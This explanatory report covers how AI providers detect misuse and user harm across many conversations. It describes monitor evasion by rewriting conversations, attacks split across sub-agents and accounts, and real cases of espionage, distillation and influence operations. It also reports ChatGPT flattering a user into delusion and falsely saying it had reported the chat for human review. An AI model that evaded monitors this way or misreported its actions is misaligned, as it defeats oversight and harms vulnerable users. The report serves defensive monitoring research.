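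In the first version, every attack included at least one conversation that broke the agent's rules. Azarafrooz then had a language model rewrite the revealing conversations to get them past the monitor that judged each conversation separately, with up to six attempts per conversation. The model succeeded with 90 of 113. Three monitors, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged both versions.

| Monitor | Attacks caught: original | Attacks caught: rewritten | Harmless scenarios flagged |
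|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| Full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Memory of 50 items | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

Judging each conversation separately caught every original attack but also flagged nearly half of the harmless scenarios. The evidence for memory across conversations comes from the rewritten attacks and the false alarms.

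Reading the full history caught no more rewritten attacks than judging conversations separately. It found five attacks that the separate judgements missed, but missed six that they caught. The history was short enough for the model to read in full, so the misses were not caused by text being cut off. According to Azarafrooz, a few suspicious conversations among dozens of apparently authorised ones looked like noise in routine work. Selecting 50 items removed much of the routine material and made the rest easier to judge.

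The test is small and uses models from one company. The rewriting also targeted the monitor that judged conversations separately, which put that monitor at a disadvantage. Azarafrooz works for a vendor, Intrinsec AI. Still, the result suggests that giving a monitor more to read does not necessarily improve it.

Some of the researchers behind the buffer ran a larger test. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating agent divided computer security tasks among sub-agents, each with its own conversation and apparently its own account. The coordinator's model solved none of the tasks alone, but it solved between 37% and 40% by directing sub-agents based on the stronger GPT-5.2, although no sub-agent knew the full task. A monitor that saw one conversation at a time almost always caught attacks split within a single conversation,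 but it caught only about 20% of those spread over several.

Their own monitor scores each request and groups it with similar requests from other conversations and accounts. If a request looks suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together. The grouping is similar to Clio's, but it happens as requests arrive, so the monitor can refuse one before the attack is complete. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

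With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, depending on its settings, and wrongly interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The monitor that judged conversations separately caught 75% and wrongly interrupted 2.7%. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the other monitor at the same false positive rate. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference came from the extra evidence.

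The advantage is smaller here than in Isak and Dressman's test, partly because these researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests. When an attack has many parts, even a monitor without memory gets many chances to catch it. The researchers write that their method "helps to catch but does not solve" this kind of misuse.

In another test, six people attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its scores and groups. It was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers often reused variants of the same jailbreak in new conversations, even after changing accounts. This gave the monitor several versions to compare.

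## Organised misuse found in real traffic

Researchers create their own test accounts and so know which are harmful, but providers have to find organised misuse among all their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the operations they have shut down. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The reports seldom explain exactly how an operation was first detected, but they often describe the traffic in enough detail to work out what each kind of monitor could have detected.

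### Fraudulent job applications

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes dozens of accounts the company banned for apparently helping people get remote jobs under false identities. The users had ChatGPT write CVs tailored to particular vacancies, invent referees to vouch for the applicants, and answer interview questions. Once an applicant seemed to have a job, the users asked for code, messages to colleagues and excuses for avoiding video calls.

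Most of these requests would pass a content check, since many honest applicants want help with a CV. Asking for a cover story to explain a login from an unauthorised country is more suspicious, but a worker who has gone abroad without telling their employer might ask for one too. The fraud is much clearer when the same group writes as both the applicant and the referee, and advertises for Americans willing to keep a company laptop at home.

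OpenAI doesn't explain what first drew its attention. It recognised the scheme partly because the methods matched those that Microsoft and Google had described in a scheme potentially connected to North Korea. It could not determine where the users were, and it saw only a small part of their activity.

By June 2025, OpenAI had found similar campaigns using scripts to produce CVs in bulk. Some users ran the operation, while others, probably contractors, completed applications and had ChatGPT write messages asking about their pay. Those messages helped reveal how the work was organised. The investigators noted that using AI at every step probably made the fraudsters more efficient but also exposed more of their work. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

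### A spying campaign made of routine tasks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

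The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This is the clearest statement in these cases that a pattern over time exposed an operation. The phrase could mean that the volume of requests was abnormal (at the attack's peak, Claude was handling several a second), that classifier flags had accumulated, or that a monitor had connected the tasks. The case therefore supports watching accounts over time but does not show which method works.

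The first alarm evidently revealed only part of the operation. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the full extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping an early warning system for autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several more cases of users splitting up a task. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, dividing the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A Russia-based team writing software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

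Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building phishing pages and malware. Its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions. This agrees with the laboratory tests of split tasks, although Anthropic gives no success rate for the smaller requests.

### Comment networks and fake newsrooms

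In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts connected to a Philippine marketing company that had generated bulk comments praising President Marcos and posted at least thousands of them on TikTok and Facebook. A ten-word comment of this kind breaks no rule, and the comments alone revealed little about who was behind them. The same users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the campaign. These described the whole operation and mentioned five TikTok channels set up to promote Marcos, which OpenAI's investigators found.

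Another network, which promoted Chinese interests, had ChatGPT draft a performance review explaining how its staff had set up and run the operation. A monitor that reads text can use such documents if it examines all of an account's conversations, not just the ones that produce comments.

Sometimes the only thing wrong with a comment is who is behind it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that generated complaints about data centres raising families' electricity bills. An American worried about their bill could honestly write the same complaint.

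In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or at least 100 batches, an average of three to four per account. A count for each account could therefore look modest. The misuse was easier to see in the text, where the program was called "fake_news_3.py" and the user had written that "no one knows the news is fake".

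In another case, a French advertising agency used a Claude account to write for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The public could see the evidence on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations in the region. It then banned the account and shared identifying details with other companies.

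Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations. It attributes the discovery of two to internal detections and five to the company's own investigations, though it doesn't always explain what prompted those investigations. The other two came from outside tips. One, from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The other, from OpenAI, was about banned users returning to OpenAI's service, and it led to a Kenyan user who was generating political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

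OpenAI has also relied on tips. It found accounts linked to suspected North Korean hackers after hearing from an industry partner (OpenAI, 2025). Such tips are evidence of what monitors miss, because someone outside the company had to point out accounts that were still active.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy a model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a business customer.

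The text of a prompt could look ordinary too. Anthropic gives an example that any company might write, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The copying became apparent when hundreds of accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Investigators connected the accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other usage records. In DeepSeek's case, accounts sent synchronised traffic, apparently to spread the load. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and made the copying harder to detect by mixing it with unrelated customers' requests.

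By September, Anthropic had attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. The text gave a stronger clue in this campaign, because Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between tags before answering. A classifier can look for such an instruction in a single exchange, but finding the size of the operation requires linking the accounts.

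Banning accounts one at a time had little effect. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together, and it may ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. It has also made Claude summarise its reasoning, so that copied answers are less useful for training.

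Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February case to argue for export controls on computer chips. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when its article appeared. Anthropic has kept private much of its evidence about who controlled the accounts, so that claim is harder to assess from the published details than the claim that many accounts were acting together.

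### Deception outside the conversation

The hardest case for content monitoring in Anthropic's September report is a network of more than 20 dating apps. A Chinese studio advertised the apps' users as real people, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages.

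The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion or role-play app. Customers were paying to talk to people who didn't exist, but Anthropic writes that neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any exchange. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which the customer had disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

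Most of the studio's accounts came through reseller networks, and Anthropic often catches such accounts with general checks for account abuse. Those checks can shut down a fraud without anyone recognising the fraud. In this case Anthropic identified the operation, banned the studio's accounts, including its employees' accounts, and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

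In the newest case, which OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026, Russian operatives also used a front, a sham research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who employed them. Much of what the centre published was their own work.

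The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, though they also used it to fabricate leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A monitor looking only for propaganda would have found little in most of this traffic, even though the reports described the centre and its work.

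OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far influence campaigns spread, the first it had disrupted at that level. OpenAI also banned a group of Iranian accounts involved in placing almost 100 articles under false names, and shared information on both operations with the authorities.

### Hazardous biology questions

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ChatGPT had given some users detailed answers about biological weapons and poisons. 이 (2026) summarised the investigation in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술*, an article for the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. Users around the world had sent hundreds of queries on these subjects since OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, and a person with high-school knowledge could follow some of the answers. OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but did not inform the authorities.

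Content monitoring should work best on requests like these. OpenAI did identify the users, but suspending an account can't take back an answer that someone has already read. The figure of hundreds is a count of queries, so it doesn't show how many answers were dangerous or how often ChatGPT refused.

Anthropic describes a case from May 2026 in which its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

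The request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and could send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and governments, but the operator returned within days. A flag on one exchange had led Anthropic to a whole group of users, and a provider that only blocked the request would not have found them.

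Anthropic's safeguards did not stop some other biology work. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which had looser safeguards, and Anthropic judged most of the help clerical. The classifier, which was designed to stop novices from making known biological weapons, also blocked little of the work in two projects on venoms and toxins.

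Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't be the only safeguard for such research, and that providers also need information about the account and the institution behind it. But an institution's name is also weak evidence. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its published cases intended harm.

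### How long the operations lasted

Few of the reports give both a starting date and a date of detection. The table lists the dates that are available.

| Operation | Earliest dated activity | Detection or removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent job applications | Not given | Reported in February 2025, with new campaigns in June |
| Espionage campaign | Not given | Detected in mid-September 2025 |
| Philippine comments | Group probably created its Facebook accounts in mid-December 2024 | Reported in June 2025 |
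| French agency's news sites | Agency registered the sites in mid-2025 | Account removed in December 2025 or later |
| Russian drone software | Work began in mid-May 2026 | Accounts banned by the end of August 2026 |
| Copying attributed to Alibaba | May 2026 | Traffic continued into July 2026 |
| Social Research Center | May 2026 or earlier | Bans announced in October 2026 |

Several of these operations appear to have lasted for months. The dates are only a rough guide to how quickly monitors caught them, because a group may set up its social media accounts before it uses ChatGPT, and a provider may close the group's accounts on its service some time before publishing the case. Anthropic caught MiniMax's copying while it was under way, but MiniMax still had time to redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

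Most of the influence material that Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine attention, so closing the account after several months could still prevent most of the harm. But in one of the data thefts in the same report, criminals went from first access to copying data in bulk within hours, so a weekly review of accounts would not have helped that victim.

### How providers choose their cases

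Anthropic states that its September report covers the most notable and novel activity it found, and that these cases "aren't typical misuse". Its broader studies are also selective. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only a subset of the accounts it banned in that period. It chose accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' methods, which leaves out those it stopped before they had done much.

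This selection probably makes content monitoring look less useful than it is. If a classifier blocks someone's first request and the person gives up, there is little to investigate or report, while a campaign that gets past the classifiers and runs for weeks leaves far more material. The chikungunya case is an exception because the investigators kept investigating after the block.

The cases also make monitoring over time look more effective than it may be. By the time a provider writes its report, investigators have connected the accounts, read the conversations and often identified the people involved. The pattern then looks obvious, but the monitor may have started with one odd payment or a tip. Large, repetitive operations are also easier to find than small, careful ones, so detecting 24,000 coordinated accounts is weak evidence that a monitor would catch three.

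A provider cannot see everything a group does. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that malicious users often combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models for different stages of their work. If a group generates text with one company's model and pictures with another's, each company has only part of the evidence.

Anthropic's September report includes neither an estimate of how many operations the company missed nor a count of the innocent accounts its investigators examined. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the recall or precision of its monitoring from the published cases. The tips from OpenAI and All Eyes on Wagner show that Anthropic missed some operations, at least for a while, but outsiders can only report the ones they notice.

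## Distress, delusion and dependence that build over weeks

Some users are themselves at risk and aren't hiding anything, unlike the people behind the fake newsrooms and dating apps, who harmed others and tried to hide it. The model's own answers may be part of the problem. Over months of conversation, a user's suicidal thoughts may deepen, or the model may encourage a delusion. Some people depend on a chatbot so heavily that they withdraw from friends and family. To detect these problems, a monitor has to read the model's answers as closely as the user's messages. Closing the account, the usual response to fraud, could leave a person in crisis worse off.

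OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of these problems. The last column of the table applies its estimates to 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive had recently given that figure, according to Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Users out of 800 million |
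|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes vaguer signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI describes these as initial estimates, and some people are counted in more than one row. The signs appear in a small share of traffic but involve a very large number of people.

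### Answers that look acceptable one at a time

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. He then wondered whether numbers might change over time. When he suggested that ordinary geometry only measures still frames of a moving picture, ChatGPT told him, "You've just pierced the veil." Toronto Life counted 36 messages between his first question and this reply. Over the next three weeks he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him.

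The reply about the veil is flattering, but it breaks no rule, and many teachers overpraise curious students. Such replies become a problem when they are repeated. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a pattern in which a person offers a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model affirms it, sometimes helping to build on it. The model keeps giving attention and reassurance without raising the objections a friend or therapist would. Each reply also becomes part of the text that the model reads before it writes the next one.

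Sympathy can cause a similar difficulty. If someone writes that they have felt empty since their grandmother died, most people would hope for a warm reply. But if they have told nobody else, the hundredth warm reply may be helping them avoid a conversation they need to have, even if it is worded the same as the first.

Dependence may leave even less evidence in the text. OpenAI defines the worrying kind as potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A user who tells a chatbot that it is easier to talk to than people could be making a passing joke. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a monitor for one-sided attachments of this kind. It rereads the dialogue after each message, as the conversation monitors in the Oxford benchmark do, and checks whether the relationship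 has become parasocial, meaning that the user treats the chatbot as a companion. It repeats each check several times independently, but none of the checks can show whether the user had the same conversation the day before.

Usage records could help detect harms that build over weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop even when no message is overtly unsafe. A provider can see that an account is active for hours every night, but a programmer with a deadline leaves the same record.

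### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system analysed every message and image he exchanged with ChatGPT and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. According to the complaint, the number flagged rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

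These are allegations by lawyers who want to prove that OpenAI could have acted. If the scores came from running the transcripts through OpenAI's classifier afterwards, they would show what the classifier could detect, but not what anyone at OpenAI saw at the time.

Many of the individual flags were weak. Of the 377 messages, 181 scored above 50% and only 23 scored above 90%. A monitor with a 90% threshold would have picked out little more than one message a week.

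A weekly count gives a much clearer picture. If there were few flags before December, the total of 377 implies an average of about 25 flags a week from January until his death. A rule that sent an account for review after ten self-harm flags in a week would probably have caught his long before April, unless most of the flags fell in a few very heavy weeks. OpenAI similarly counts high-risk requests to GPT-5 when it decides which organisations to warn.

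A monitor that tracked the share of flagged messages could have missed the rise in flags, because his use of ChatGPT was also growing. The complaint alleges that it went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a chat means one message, his weekly total rose from roughly 250 messages to 2,100. Three flags among 250 messages and 21 among 2,100 are both about 1%. The growth in use was visible in usage records. By March, the complaint says, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning.

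The complaint also describes a failure of content monitoring. On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph that showed he was preparing to end his life, and the classifier scored it 0% for self-harm. If the monitor had kept even a short note of the earlier flags, there would have been reason to distrust that score.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the lawsuit quotes selected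 parts of the chats that need more context, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

If ChatGPT did direct him to help more than 100 times, a monitor could also use the number of those replies as a signal. Referring someone to a crisis line once is sensible, but after dozens of referrals to the same person, another may not make any difference.

None of this shows how well a weekly count would work across all users. The complaint describes one person, who is known to have died. It contains no data on how many others had ten flags in a week for other reasons, such as recovering from a crisis, volunteering on a helpline or writing a novel about a crisis.

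### What OpenAI's classifiers found in the Brooks transcripts

A self-harm classifier would have been little use to Allan Brooks because his conversations were mostly about mathematics and saving the world. The warning signs were in ChatGPT's replies. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, former OpenAI safety researcher Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain more than a million words. Tech Justice Law, which represents Brooks in a lawsuit against OpenAI, says he spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days, or over 14 hours a day.

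Adler ran the transcripts through classifiers for qualities in a chatbot's replies that can reinforce delusions. OpenAI had developed the classifiers in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released them publicly earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Landymore adds that OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations. Adler thought that if someone at the company had been using them, "the concerning signs were there".

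One agreeable message means almost nothing, since a user who has done a sum correctly should hear that it is right. The signal gets stronger as messages accumulate. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that 40% of a chatbot's ordinary replies count as unwavering agreement, and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance that at least nine of ten replies would count is

10 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6 + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0017

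or about one conversation in 600. With millions of conversations a day, that would happen constantly. But 170 agreeable replies out of 200, the proportion in Brooks's transcripts, would practically never happen by chance.

Replies in a real conversation aren't independent of each other. Someone who spends an afternoon checking correct homework will get a long run of agreement, and so will someone whose project is going well. Landymore's account gives no rate for ordinary conversations, so it is hard to tell how unusual Brooks's 85% was. ChatGPT was known for flattery at the time, and a threshold low enough to flag him might also have flagged many contented users. Running the classifiers on a sample of ordinary conversations would settle this, and OpenAI is best placed to do it.

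Combining signals would help narrow the list. Few people spend 14 hours a day talking to a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything they say, tells them they are unique, and says governments must hear about their discovery. Adler reports that ChatGPT urged Brooks to contact the US National Security Agency about security flaws he believed he had found. A summary of Brooks's account, like those Anthropic makes for computer use, could have shown these facts together in a few lines.

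When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It told him that it had and that people would review the case. Both claims were false, because ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether a classifier has raised a flag, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. The team didn't need to detect a pattern to recognize the problem, because he had described severe psychological harm in plain words.

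### Long conversations in tests

A model's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI acknowledged this on the day the Raines first sued, writing that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The Raine complaint cites a gap in OpenAI's published test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in what appear to be single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in dialogues with several turns. The dialogues may also have been harder in other ways, so length might not explain the whole difference.

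In August 2026, Moore, Mock and colleagues published *DelusionEval*, an independent test that used real chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusional thinking, from using chatbots. They cut the histories into 589 usable windows of up to 20 messages each. For each of the user's messages in a window, a newer model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. A language model then scored the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

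The researchers then gave the model more of the earlier conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the standard window and in 41.1% with 350 more messages. The final messages were the same, so something in the longer history caused the increase.

One explanation is that the model imitates bad replies already in the transcript. To allow for this, the researchers controlled for how often each behaviour had occurred in earlier replies. Another 100 messages of history still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of replies that built up a personal relationship by about six. It lowered the rate at which the model discouraged harm by about four points. The effects on flattery and on helping with harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

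Newer models generally did better, though not consistently. In the original transcripts, which the researchers had chosen for harmful behaviour, 86.2% of replies met their criteria for delusional content. On the same conversations, the figure was 15.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 5.0% for a small Qwen model. Extra reasoning had little effect.

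These results may understate the problem because Moore and colleagues tested the models without the memory features that carry information between a user's conversations. The study had few participants, who were chosen because they had been harmed, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary users. The scoring model agreed with human judgement 77.9% of the time, which is good enough to compare models but would lead to many mistakes if a provider used it to flag individual messages.

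A model taking part in a long conversation is badly placed to judge it. Brooks stopped believing his delusion after describing it to Google's Gemini. According to the account excerpted by Longreads, Gemini recognised the fantasy because it received the whole story in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece. A separate monitor has the same advantage if it starts from a summary of what has happened.

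### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record. It uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory, which stores a user's preferences.

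Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that she can't see a reason to go on living. On Thursday she opens a new conversation and asks for help with an advertisement to find her dog a new home. A monitor that reads only the second conversation would find nothing wrong. With a note about Monday's conversation, ChatGPT could still help with the advertisement, but also ask how she is and suggest someone she could talk to. OpenAI trained the model to use such notes to calm the situation, refuse dangerous details or steer towards something safer.

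OpenAI's safety summaries go to ChatGPT, which can change its next answer without waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic's Clio and its summaries of computer use instead help staff decide what to investigate. OpenAI also has separate ways to involve other people, including notices to parents and trusted contacts.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations and reports how much more often the model gave the intended safe response.

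| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of responses falling short, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three-quarters of the failures. The starting rate can't have been higher than about 67%, because the improvement would then take it past 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. On either reading, the earlier model failed at least a third of these hard self-harm tests.

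The improvements also can't be credited to the summaries alone, because OpenAI changed its policies and trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs at the same time. The summaries cover other conversations, so they may have played no part in the results within a single conversation. Testing the same model with and without the summaries would isolate their effect on safe responses. OpenAI published such a comparison only for everyday chats, where users had no meaningful preference between the two versions.

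In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more because ChatGPT acts on the summaries. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had a trivial error. If the scale starts at 1, it could also mean that five in six were perfect and one in six was badly wrong. A summary that mistakes a line from a user's short story for a confession could affect later conversations until it expires.

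OpenAI doesn't report how often the system writes a summary about someone who was never at risk. Its rate can't be judged from the test on everyday chats, because false alarms are most likely in conversations that sound dangerous but aren't. OpenAI also doesn't say how long the "limited time" is, although mental health experts helped set it. The system would miss the kind of slow change alleged in the Raine case if the period were too short, and ChatGPT would treat people as fragile well after they had recovered if it were too long.

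### Judging the course of a conversation

Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists and researchers in London, argue that chatbot safety tests usually measure the wrong thing. Most grade a single answer, often the last in a short scripted conversation, but the harmful cases now reaching clinicians can involve hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues compare this kind of testing to an alcohol programme that treats only people who are already visibly jaundiced.

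One proposal is to score every turn and follow the scores through the conversation. An existing test, Psychosis-bench, does this over 12 turns. It gives each answer 0 if it brings the user back to reality, 1 if it perpetuates the delusion and 2 if it amplifies it. A second score, also from 0 to 2, measures how far the answer enables harm, and a third measure counts offers of help. Following the scores in order shows changes that a total would hide. For example, a model that scores 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 for delusion has the same total as one that scores 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, but the first stopped amplifying the delusion while the second began to.

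A provider could also calculate the same scores during live conversations. The researchers suggest measuring how many turns pass before the first high-risk sign, whether the model ever challenges a false belief, and what happens after the challenge. The provider could then point users to human support before they write anything an ordinary classifier would flag. Morrin and colleagues still want checks on single answers for acute dangers, where a gradual score would be too slow.

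The tests are still much shorter than the cases that prompted them. Most multi-turn methods use about five turns, and OpenAI's longest published test of self-harm conversations in 2025 had 40. In that test, GPT-5's August version got worse as conversations got longer, while the October version held up better. Morrin and colleagues recommend periodically checking short tests against long, realistic ones. A five-turn score is useful as an early warning only if it predicts what happens after 300 turns.

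A simpler solution is to cap the length of conversations, as Microsoft temporarily did in 2023 after its Bing chatbot produced disturbing messages late in a long session with a journalist. A cap doesn't require judging the user's state of mind, but it interrupts everyone who reaches it, whether or not they are distressed, and a determined user can start a new conversation.

### Inferring a state of mind from chat history

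Morrin and colleagues also set out the main objection to this kind of monitoring, which is that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people may write almost the same words when one is settled and the other is close to crisis. Some psychiatric patients at the highest risk say the least, while some whose thoughts sound completely disconnected from reality pose no danger to anyone. Counting flags is more likely to detect people who talk openly about their distress, and would miss someone who stops mentioning it after making a decision.

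Experts also disagree about what a good answer looks like. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so a classifier trained on such judgments learns from inconsistent labels.

The cause of harm is even harder to establish. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, describes a man who had long, personal exchanges with a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot treated his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, and this idea became a large part of his delusions. The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but the man's drug use was also a cause, and nobody can know how the episode would have gone without the chatbot.

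Serious cases are also rare, so false flags would probably outnumber correct ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a monitor found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would correctly flag 135 of every 100,000 users and wrongly flag about 1,000. Across 800 million users, that would be about eight million false flags a week.

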